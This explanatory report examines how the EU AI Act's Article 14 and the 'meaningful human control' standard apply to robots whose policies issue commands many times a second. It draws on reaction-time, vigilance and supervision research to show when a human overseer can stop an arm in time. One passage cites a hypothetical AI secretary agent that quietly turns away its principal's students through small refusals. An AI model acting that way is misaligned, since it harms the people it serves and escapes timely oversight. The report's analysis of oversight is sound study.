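# Human oversight law and robots that act in milliseconds

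## Why do human oversight rules and robot speed conflict?

Human oversight rules require people to stay in charge of machines that can act by themselves. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee certain AI systems while those systems run. For weapons, many states and campaign groups want "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough control over a weapon and its use of force to be responsible for the result. But robots send commands to their motors tens to thousands of times a second. Nobody can judge commands at that rate, so a rule that made a person approve each one would effectively ban the robot. Whether Article 14 or meaningful human control goes that far depends a good deal on what counts as an action.

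The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which face the law's strictest requirements short of a ban (systems that identify people remotely from biometric data are one example). According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had already endorsed seven requirements for trustworthy AI in a 2019 policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, which put human agency and oversight first. The paper warned that machines had begun to make and carry out decisions without human intervention, and that those decisions could rest on incomplete data, tampering by an attacker, bias or error. It also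 proposed that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

Meaningful human control started as a campaigners' phrase. An early use is in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the organisation with coining the term. The 2013 paper responded to a British military doctrine note that had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". States have debated such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the standard is still a proposal. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*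 (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) groups the concerns behind it into four: a machine may be unable to follow the laws of war, nobody may be answerable when it breaks them, a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity, and autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start and too fast for people to react to. The proposal is therefore partly meant to address speed, which Article 14 does not mention.

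### How a robot turns decisions into motion

A robot moves by running a control loop. Sensors measure the positions of its joints and the robot's surroundings, a computer calculates what to do and sends a command to the motors, and the cycle repeats. Engineers give the loop's rate in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

Robots that have learned their behaviour from data usually run several control loops, one inside another. Zhang and Deng (2026) describe the common arrangement in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. The top loop runs the policy, the AI model that turns sensor data into movements. It runs at 5 to 50 Hz and nearly always outputs the next target position for the joints or the hand. A conventional controller beneath it, running at up to 1,000 Hz, compares that target with the joint's actual position and speed and converts the difference into torque, the turning force at the joint. Lower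 loops regulate the motor current at even higher rates.

Most of the fastest control loops contain no AI. They apply fixed formulas that engineers have tuned by hand, although a few walking robots have policies that set torques directly. The robot arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), for example, takes 125 commands a second, but its policy produces only 25. Software fills the gap by dividing each 40-millisecond step into five evenly spaced smaller ones, so a person who checked all 125 commands would mostly be checking interpolation.

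The AI model, for its part, often runs less frequently than the rate of its outputs suggests. Zhang and Deng put one pass through a large robot model at 50 to 300 milliseconds, which is too slow for joints that expect a new target at 50 Hz or more. The usual remedy is for the model to predict a "chunk" of targets covering half a second to two seconds of motion, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next chunk. In one set-up in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, the robot uses up one action every 50 milliseconds but the network runs only once per eight actions, every 400 milliseconds. The small arm in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) receives ten joint targets at a time, about a third of a second of motion at the intended 30 Hz. (On the bench it managed a little under 20 Hz, which stretches the same ten targets to about half a second.)

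Chunks create a safety risk. If someone steps in front of the arm in the middle of a chunk, the part already under way does not adjust. Only the controllers beneath the policy respond, by holding the arm to its commanded course. As Zhang and Deng point out, these controllers cannot distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle. The arm therefore pushes harder as it falls further behind its target, until something yields or a limit trips. Designers can reduce this risk with force sensors, springs in the joints or torque limits, but must add them beneath the policy.

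### An example robot

The examples from here on use an invented robot with a wheeled base and one arm. Its joint loop runs at 1,000 Hz and its AI policy at 50 Hz, both at the top of the ranges that Zhang and Deng report. The tip of its arm moves at 1 metre per second, so it travels 1 millimetre between joint commands and 2 centimetres between policy outputs. The joint loop runs 20 times for each policy output.

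The robot first works in a warehouse, where it takes boxes from shelves while human pickers walk the same aisles. Later it works in a hospital as part of a medical device, close to patients who may not be able to step aside. Since the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, the two workplaces fall under different EU rules.

### Three meanings of "action"

People who argue about whether a human can review a robot's every action often mean different things by "action". A motor command is one instruction from one pass of a control loop, whether a position target from the policy or a torque from the joint loop. A movement is a stretch of motion with a recognisable purpose, such as reaching for a box. A task is the whole job somebody wanted done, such as fetching the box and bringing it to the packing table. The table gives the number of each for the example robot over an eight-hour shift without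 breaks, assuming a movement takes one second and a task takes one minute.

| Meaning of "action" | Duration | Number in a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command (joint loop) | 1 millisecond | 28.8 million |
| Motor command (AI policy) | 20 milliseconds | 1.44 million |
| Movement | 1 second | 28,800 |
| Task | 1 minute | 480 |

One person could approve 480 tasks in a day, but no workforce a warehouse could afford would get through 1.44 million policy outputs. People who call review of each action impossible and people who call it merely expensive may both be right, because they may mean different things by "action".

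Robot engineers normally use "action" in its smallest sense, as *LIBERO-RIG* does when it counts one action per control step. The weapons debate uses a much larger unit. Article 36 wanted human control over "individual attacks", and accepted that a single attack may include several target objects. That demand does not cover a missile's steering corrections in flight. The unit in EU law is less clear, because Article 14 says an overseer (the person who oversees the running system) must be able to override the system's "output". For the example robot, this could mean a single position target or the fetched box. Chunks make "action" even harder to define. The robot in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* discards the rest of a chunk when a newer prediction arrives, so a person who approved each chunk would be approving some motion that never happens.

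Defining an action as a whole task does not resolve the conflict, because the danger often lies in the individual movements. A supervisor who approves "fetch the box from shelf 12" has not seen the path the robot's elbow will take, which may pass through the spot where a colleague is standing. Reviewing single motor commands would not reveal the danger either, because each one moves the arm's tip by only a millimetre or two centimetres and would look harmless. Each movement lasts only a second, so approving movements one by one would nearly halt the work.

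*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for software agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews every reply and every declined meeting, she gains nothing by delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she learns too late that the agent has been turning away her students, through refusals that were each reasonable but added up to an unreasonable week. A robot can likewise take small steps that each pass inspection but add up to a result that would not. The secretary's mistakes build up over days, so an evening spent with the records could still limit the damage, whereas the robot's can build up in half a second.

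### In, on and out of the loop

Per-action review means a person approves each action before the machine carries it out. It is a demanding form of what is called a human in the loop, where the system cannot act until a person has acted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the person neither watches nor intervenes while the system runs.

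*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) treats a person in the loop and a person on the loop as different in kind. A process with a person in the loop cannot proceed until that person approves, whereas a process with a person on the loop runs by default, and the person can change or stop it. On this account, a rule that the computer acts only after approval is a different form of oversight from a rule that it acts unless someone objects within a few seconds, even if the two feel alike to the operator. The same distinction appears in a scale for weapons that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At its third level, the program selects targets and a human must approve each attack. At the fourth, the program attacks while a human supervises and can abort, and at the fifth, no human is involved after planning and activation.

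These labels describe a robot's individual processes, not the whole robot. Baum and Laux show this with a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For emergency braking, the driver has at most adjusted the settings beforehand. The warehouse robot could be set up similarly, with a worker confirming each fetch, a supervisor watching the arm with a stop button within reach, and nobody monitoring the motor commands. A demand to "keep a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies which process.

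A person cannot approve every motor command before a robot executes it. If the robot's policy produces 50 outputs per second and a person needs only one second to approve each, reviewing one second of motion takes 50 seconds. Withholding a command during review also has physical consequences, because an arm holding a box at full stretch needs new torque commands in every cycle unless brakes lock its joints. The European Commission acknowledged in 2019 that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It also listed looser arrangements, including a "human in command", who decides when and how to use the system.

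*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that real-time human oversight can become a bottleneck, which gives organisations a reason to oversee less. It proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the one awaiting approval. This could work for whole tasks, since a robot can fetch other boxes while a supervisor considers a doubtful one. It doesn't help within a single movement, because each command depends on where the previous one left the arm.

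With a switch, the supervisor does not have to approve anything, so the number of actions is no longer a problem. But the switch still has to work in time. If the arm covers the last half metre to a picker's shoulder before the supervisor has noticed and pressed the button, the supervisor was nominally on the loop but could not stop the arm in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that as weapons attack faster, supervision of them may become a formality while everyone still believes that a human is in control. An oversight rule can therefore fail at robot speed in two ways, by requiring approvals that nobody can give or by accepting a supervisor who can no longer change the outcome. Do Article 14 and meaningful human control require a person to review each action, or do they require a kind of control that people can exercise at these speeds?

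## How much can a person do in the time a robot takes to act?

A person takes between a quarter of a second and several seconds to respond to a machine that goes wrong. In one second, a modern robot may issue 20 commands or 1,000. That is too many to review one by one, but a person may still have time to prevent an injury, because an arm that receives 1,000 commands a second can be moving slowly.

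### Published control rates

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot whose joints receive 1,000 commands a second. The policy above them sets new joint targets at 200 Hz, and a slower layer interprets the scene and the user's requests. Unlike most robots, this one uses a learned network even for the 1,000 Hz loop, so anyone who wanted to check every output of an AI model would have to check all 1,000. (Figure has since unveiled a successor, Helix 2.5, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.)

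Policies at 50 Hz are more common. The humanoids in *SENTINEL* (2025) and *Language-Forcing* (2026) run at that rate, and so do the robots in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) and *π∗0.6* (2025). NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) pairs a language model with a separate action model, which runs at 120 Hz according to *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *NebulaVLA* (2026) has a similar two-part design but a much slower action model. The table uses a secondary source, Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, for the language layer of the original Helix.

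| Model | Commands to the robot | Slower computation behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | joints 1,000 Hz, policy 200 Hz | language layer 7–9 Hz in the original Helix |
| GR00T N1 | policy 120 Hz | language layer 10 Hz |
| SENTINEL | joints 200 Hz, policy 50 Hz | 16–26 milliseconds per pass of the model |
| Language-Forcing | policy 50 Hz | new chunk every 0.4 seconds |
| Gemini Robotics | policy 50 Hz | about 0.25 seconds from observation to chunk |
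| NebulaVLA | policy about 20 Hz | planning layer about 10 Hz |

These are mostly design rates, and a robot may fall short of them, as the small arm in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* did in bench tests.

Planning can be far slower. *GIVE* (2026) presents a model that follows pointing gestures and queries a language model once at the start of each phase of a task. The query takes about 4.65 seconds, and the policy then needs another 3.42 seconds to compute a chunk of motion. A person could read a plan and reject it in that time.

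### How fast people press a stop button

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide a person's response into noticing the movement, deciding what to do and moving the hand. Noticing typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the movement is hard to see. For the hand they use Fitts' law, a formula in which the time grows with the distance to the target and shrinks with the target's size:

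*hand time = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)*

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and k is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. A hand 40 centimetres from a 4-centimetre button would take 0.24 to 0.41 seconds to reach it.

People are quicker when they already hold the control. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) had twelve men watch an industrial arm repeat a task and press a stop button on a hand-held controller whenever the arm moved erratically. After lifting their fingers from a touch pad, they took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average to press the button, depending on its size and position. These times leave out noticing the erratic movement and deciding to respond.

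Helander and colleagues measured the whole response in a pilot experiment with nine men. A robot arm moved back and forth 20 to 30 times per trial and overshot its target on three of those movements, and the men hit a palm button when they saw it overshoot. They took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45 centimetres per second, because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The shorter time is close to a simple reaction time, which is the time a person needs to give a known response to an expected signal. The task was easier than a warehouse supervisor's would usually be, because the men had practised and had only one fault to look for.

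Surprise makes people slower and less consistent. In a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues (1984), described by Helander and colleagues, participants pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead. They pressed stop after 0.53 seconds on average, but the average plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds, and a safety limit has to allow for the slow responses. A Japanese industry body recommended a limit of 14 centimetres per second for programming a robot by hand. At that speed, the arm would travel about 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, which is roughly the closest a worker's face would come to the arm. American and international standards at the time allowed 25 centimetres per second, a figure Helander and colleagues called arbitrary. At that speed, the arm would travel about 36 centimetres in the same time.

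The decision is the hardest part to quantify. Helander and colleagues treat it as a choice between two possible errors, missing a danger and stopping the robot needlessly. If restarting is a nuisance, or managers want to keep the line moving, workers will wait for clearer evidence before they stop the robot.

Experience can also make people wait longer before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to help when it got into difficulty. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, and the stuck robot put nobody in danger. Waiting can prevent needless interventions in a task like this, but the same habit could be dangerous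 near a fast robot arm.

### How fast drivers take over from an automated car

Drivers who take back control from an automated car are usually slower than people at a stop button, because they may be looking elsewhere and have to work out what is happening before they steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In highly urgent situations, which mostly meant a collision within eight seconds, the mean fell to 2.25 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or other device averaged 3.61 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds for those who were not. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over in the same experiment.

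A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, links alerts to 64.7% shorter takeover times. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, it links urgent requests to longer times. Faster takeovers are not necessarily better, since the meta-analysis also links them to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes.

Averages like these make human supervision look somewhat better than it is. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could be much slower than the mean, and that the collisions come from those outliers. Participants also knew they were in an experiment. But a robot supervisor who only has to press a button has an easier task than a driver who must regain control of a moving vehicle. Takeover times are therefore a better guide for a remote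 operator who must steer the arm to safety than for someone standing next to it with a stop button.

### How long people stay alert

The stop-button experiments tested people who were watching closely for a limited time. An overseer may have to watch for hours, and attention fades well before then, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

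*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which participants watched or listened for occasional signals and performed worse after the first half hour. Other experiments found that people also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes.

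Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may demand stronger evidence before responding, or their attention may briefly lapse altogether. Klein and Feltmate review an analysis of 30 studies that supports a version of the second explanation, in which people begin by expecting too many signals and respond less often as they learn how rare signals are. If that is right, a robot that rarely fails is especially hard to supervise, because the person watching it learns that pressing the button is almost always a mistake.

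In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses.

A robot arm swinging towards a colleague should be easier to notice than laboratory signals, which are often faint. But *Underload on the Road*, a review of partially automated driving, predicts that vigilance will suffer among drivers who only monitor the car, a job similar to a robot supervisor's. An employer who relies on a one-second response throughout an eight-hour shift would need evidence of response times from the end of the shift, not only from its first ten minutes.

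### When an intervention comes in time

A stop prevents harm only if it takes full effect within the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of danger and the harm:

*time to notice + decide + press + transmit + stop ≤ intervention window*

Helander and colleagues compare the first three terms of this condition with the time the arm needs to reach the person. The signal must then get to the robot, which takes 2 milliseconds over the wired link in SENTINEL. *Fast and Cost-effective Speculative Edge-Cloud Decoding with Early Exits* (2025) reports 120 milliseconds between a robot dog and its server over Wi-Fi. Finally, the robot has to brake. The braking time depends on the robot's model, speed and settings, and manufacturers publish it in graphs, such as those in Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*.

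Suppose the example robot's arm moves at 1 metre per second and its supervisor takes one second to notice, decide and press stop. The signal takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the arm then brakes evenly to a halt over 0.3 seconds. The arm travels 1 metre before the press, 10 centimetres before the signal arrives and 15 centimetres while braking, when its average speed is half its full speed. The total is 1.25 metres. By the time braking starts, the joint loop has sent 1,100 commands and the policy has produced 55 outputs.

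If a picker is standing half a metre away when the arm first turns towards them, the arm reaches them at full speed after half a second, and the supervisor presses the stop button half a second later. An automatic sensor stop with a delay of 0.1 seconds would halt the same arm within 25 centimetres, half the distance to the picker.

The same arithmetic gives the highest arm speed at which each kind of response would protect the picker. The limit is 0.5 metres divided by the sum of the human response time and 0.25 seconds, which covers transmission and half the braking time. Only half counts because the arm slows down as it brakes. The table uses the same transmission and braking times in every row and takes the human response times from the experiments above.

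| Who or what responds | Time until the press | Travel at 1 m/s | Highest speed for a person 0.5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sensor stop | none | 0.25 m | 2.0 m/s |
| Practised men who expect the fault, fastest average | 0.25 s | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Surprised person, average | 0.53 s | 0.78 m | 0.64 m/s |
| Supervisor in the example | 1.0 s | 1.25 m | 0.40 m/s |
| Surprised person, slow response | 1.42 s | 1.67 m | 0.30 m/s |
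| Driver in an urgent takeover, average | 2.25 s | 2.50 m | 0.20 m/s |

Even the practised men at their fastest would stop the arm only as it touched the picker. The supervisor in the example can stop the arm in time only if it moves at 0.4 metres per second or less. In practice, a slower arm also takes less time to brake. With the same deceleration as before, this raises the supervisor's limit only to about 0.43 metres per second, because the human response takes up most of the time.

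This calculation does not use the control rate. If the joint loop ran at 500 Hz instead of 1,000, it would send half as many commands before the brakes engaged, and the arm would still travel 1.25 metres. A high control rate rules out per-action review, but it has little bearing on whether supervision can work, which depends on speed, distance and warning time.

A warehouse can change all three. It can slow the arm to 0.4 metres per second near people, or keep pickers more than 1.25 metres away from it. Supervisors also have plenty of time to respond to some dangers. If a robot turns into the wrong aisle 10 metres from the nearest person and moves at 1 metre per second, the supervisor has 10 seconds to act. But in the hospital, the arm may have to work 10 centimetres from a patient, and the same supervisor could then protect the patient only if the arm moved at 8 centimetres per second or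 less.

Alarms shorten the time people need to notice a danger. But the robot must detect the danger before it can raise an alarm, and by then it can usually brake without waiting for anyone.

How quickly a robot responds also depends on the route a command takes. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, a changed instruction can affect only the next chunk of motion. The humanoid in *Language-Forcing* executes 0.4 seconds of motion before it requests a new chunk, which takes another 91 milliseconds on average to compute. A supervisor who sent a stop command through such a robot's language model might wait almost half a second for any effect. At 1 metre per second, that wait would use up nearly all of the picker's half metre.

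### One person, several robots

All of these figures assume that the supervisor is looking at the right robot. If one person instead watches ten warehouse robots in turn, for one second each, a danger that arises just after they look away from a robot goes unseen for nine seconds. The arm could then travel up to 10.25 metres before it stopped. To protect a picker half a metre away, every arm would have to move at less than 5 centimetres per second.

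Researchers estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, from how long a robot can run without attention (activity time) and how long the person must spend on it when it needs help (interaction time). In the simplest version, one person can look after about six robots if each runs for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. Fan-out measures whether the work gets done, but not whether the person could react to a sudden movement.

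In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. They could manage 5 to 10 drones and still keep track of the situation, but with larger fleets, of up to 15, they shifted towards reacting to exceptions. A simulator study of six pilots is weak evidence for a general limit. Drones the pilot was not steering could also resolve route conflicts, hold their position or fly home by themselves, so the 5 to 10 figure applies to supervising drones that handle many urgent problems without the pilot.

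Low average workloads can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses the time that one robot needed human help during training to estimate how busy ten such robots would keep a single operator. The estimates ranged from 8.5% to 30.8% of the operator's time, depending on the task. As the paper notes, these averages put no bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. For the most demanding task, each robot needed help about 3% of the time. If the robots get into trouble independently of one another, then when one needs help, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the other nine already does.

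Some laboratories divide the work. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots that are learning new tasks. One operates robots remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The other walks the floor, resets and watches the robots, and can force any of them into human control with a portable keyboard. The person steering one robot does not have to watch the other eleven, but the person on the floor must still watch them all.

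*Reverse to Advance* proposes that alerts should queue and that only the robot awaiting help should pause. This suits a robot that has dropped a box or cannot find a shelf, because it can wait safely for a minute. A robot whose arm is already moving towards a picker has to stop before its alert joins the queue, because the operator may be busy with another robot.

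## What does Article 14 require of an overseer?

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to build it so that the people who oversee it can understand, monitor, override and stop it. It places no duties on the overseer directly. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to suitable people. Apart from one rule on biometric identification, neither article requires anyone to approve each action. But oversight has to be effective, and a nurse with the authority to stop a robot arm has little effect on the outcome if the arm hits the patient before the nurse can act.

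### The text of Article 14

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their displays and controls, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The article doesn't specify a response time or detection rate that would count as effective. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this requirement a functional standard that prescribes relatively little.

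"In use" is also open to interpretation. Baum and Laux distinguish the deployer's runtime, when the system is processing inputs, from the provider's runtime, which lasts from first deployment until the system is retired. If "in use" means the deployer's runtime, a hospital that only read its robot's logs each evening would not be overseeing it under Article 14.

Paragraph 2 directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular" those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and robustness. Oversight therefore mainly supplements those requirements. If a manufacturer fits motors too weak to injure anyone, the overseer has less to guard against. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which in a hospital might include a visitor leaning across the bed while the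 arm is moving.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build a stop button into the arm and instruct the deployer to keep a nurse within reach of it. Since the measures must match the risk and the autonomy, a provider can't easily argue that a robot needs less oversight because it is too fast to oversee.

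Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. According to the European Commission's edition of the text, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or else to disregard, override or reverse its output;
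- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not support every ability to the same degree in every system.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, compared an earlier version of the Act with their own conditions for effective oversight. Two of these are causal power, the ability to change what the system does, and epistemic access, adequate knowledge of the system and its situation. They find causal power in abilities (d) and (e), and both conditions in the deployer's duties. An overseer can have one without the other. For example, a nurse may see the arm veer off course but lack causal power because no button is within reach, or hold the button but lack epistemic access while facing the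 next bed.

### What the deployer must do

Suppose the example robot now works in the hospital. Its arm carries a scanning head over patients in bed, often 10 centimetres from the body, and a nurse oversees it. The robot's manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also monitor the robot according to the manufacturer's instructions, and stop using it for as long as it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

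The manufacturer must specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues think nothing clearly obliges the hospital to put them into practice. They accept that deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but doubt that this duty extends to setting up complex oversight arrangements. This gap looks small for simple measures. If the manual requires a nurse to stand within reach of the stop button during a scan, a hospital that sends the nurse elsewhere is not following the provider's instructions. The objection is stronger where oversight needs a new organisation around the robot, such as a control room staffed on every shift.

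The division of duties between providers and deployers also makes automation bias awkward to address. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of this bias on providers alone. Lawmakers had discussed shifting a significant part of oversight towards deployers, but the final wording does not reflect this. The manufacturer can put a warning on the nurse's screen, but the hospital decides how many robots the nurse watches and for how long. The vigilance experiments suggest that hours of uneventful watching erode attention whatever the screen shows.

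Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further than Article 14 on one point. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. In the hospital robot, the joint controllers could enforce a speed cap that the AI policy above them cannot change. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, so leaving out the cap would not by itself be a breach.

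### Does a person have to approve each action?

Article 14(5) is the strongest textual evidence that Article 14 does not generally require a person to review each action. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a person already had to approve every output of every high-risk system, lawmakers would have had little reason to write a special approval rule for this one.

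Paragraph 5 introduces a requirement for approval, rather than merely raising the number of approvers from one to two. It applies "in addition" to the other requirements, but the earlier paragraphs don't require anyone's approval. They give overseers the ability to override an output, which presupposes that the output stands unless somebody objects. Recital 73 supports this reading. It calls the two-person check an "enhanced" requirement and says that overseers should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene", which includes deciding to let the system carry on.

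The article also requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, which implies that some high-risk systems act by themselves. Paragraph 4 mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform human decisions, so the article must also cover systems whose outputs take effect without a human decision.

The recital also says that the two-person check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. EU or national law can waive the check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Lawmakers who took this much care over the delay to one face match are unlikely to have required, without saying so, approval of 1.44 million policy outputs in a robot's shift.

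Although the argument from paragraph 5 shows that approval is not a general requirement, a particular risk could still call for it under paragraph 3. For the hospital robot, it might be proportionate to have the nurse confirm each scan before the arm first comes close to the patient. A nurse at the bedside could give one confirmation per one-minute task.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who review each output of a decision-support system and choose whether to defer to it. They have to decide the case anyway, so the review fits into their work. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm analysis from In Principle, describes the opposite extreme, in which the overseer checks only the system's overall operation. If an AI system decides on pay rises, for instance, the overseer ignores individual decisions and ensures that the results as a whole stay within a set level of parity. This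 would work poorly for the hospital, because one bad movement can injure a patient even when average performance is excellent.

### The power to override "in any particular situation"

The phrase "in any particular situation" in Article 14(4)(d) is the best argument for a stricter reading. It could mean that the overseer must be able to override every output, including a position target that lasts 20 milliseconds.

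An overseer can have the power to override outputs without having to review each one, just as a passenger can pull the emergency brake without approving every turn of the wheels. But the overseer must actually have that power, and nobody can override a single position target before the robot has acted on it. So either the article sets a condition that no such robot can meet, or "output" refers to something larger than a single position target.

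The power to override an output makes more sense when applied to a robot's movement or task, where a person can still change the result, than to each motor command. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs that can influence physical environments. The list is not exhaustive, so a motor command such as a position target could also count as an output. But the Act also classes AI in certain regulated products as high-risk and sets conditions for selling it. If a person had to be able to override every motor command individually, no provider could meet those conditions for a robot with a learned policy, and they would amount to an unstated ban.

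Reading "output" at a level where intervention can work is more convincing than the two other ways to reconcile the phrase with robot speed. The first relies on the word "or", because ability (d) includes deciding not to use the system at all. A nurse who sees that a patient is restless and scans by hand instead has exercised that ability. But if that were enough, the power to override would add nothing, and a patient may become restless after the scan has begun. The second relies on "as appropriate and proportionate", but a provider could interpret those words broadly enough to excuse almost anything.

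Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 concerns only whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 requires that person to be effective as an overseer. On this view, a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything might satisfy the words of Article 22 but would not provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. The path of a robot's elbow is hardly the kind of decision Article 22 covers, although a robot's choice of which patient to scan first might come closer.

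### The five abilities at the bedside

The table applies the five abilities to the hospital robot, using the three meanings of "action" and the timings from the earlier examples. The nurse takes one second to notice, decide and press stop.

| Ability | Motor command | Movement | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | No, there are 50 to 1,000 a second | Yes, if the arm is slow and in view | Yes |
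| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Not applicable, since the nurse makes no judgement | Partly, through training | Yes, through training and feedback |
| (c) Interpret the output | No | Only if the robot shows its path in advance | Yes |
| (d) Not use, or override | No | Only if the arm is slow or waits for a reply | Yes, before or during the scan |
| (e) Intervene or stop | No, about 55 policy outputs pass before braking starts | Only if it lasts longer than the nurse's response | Yes, if the arm has a safe state |

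To understand the robot's limitations, the nurse needs to know how its motor commands make it behave, but nobody needs to read the commands themselves. For example, an arm moving in chunks may not adjust when a patient shifts position. If the manufacturer left this out of the instructions, the nurse would find it hard to monitor the arm properly, because an arm about to press on a patient looks the same as one about to stop.

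Whether a nurse can interpret the robot's output depends on what the robot displays. A nurse might understand a projected outline of the arm's path, but not a list of joint angles. Showing only the next chunk would not help much, because a chunk covers at most about two seconds of motion and the nurse needs one second to react. To be useful, the display would have to show the path for the whole scan, and the robot would have to follow it.

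Whether the nurse can override or stop a single movement depends mostly on the arm's speed. At 1 metre per second, the arm finishes a one-metre movement in one second, but with the earlier signal and braking times, the nurse's stop takes full effect only after 1.4 seconds. At 8 centimetres per second, the limit worked out earlier for the hospital, the same movement takes 12.5 seconds and the nurse can interrupt it almost anywhere. So when the manufacturer and the hospital set the arm's speed, they also decide whether the nurse has abilities (d) and (e).

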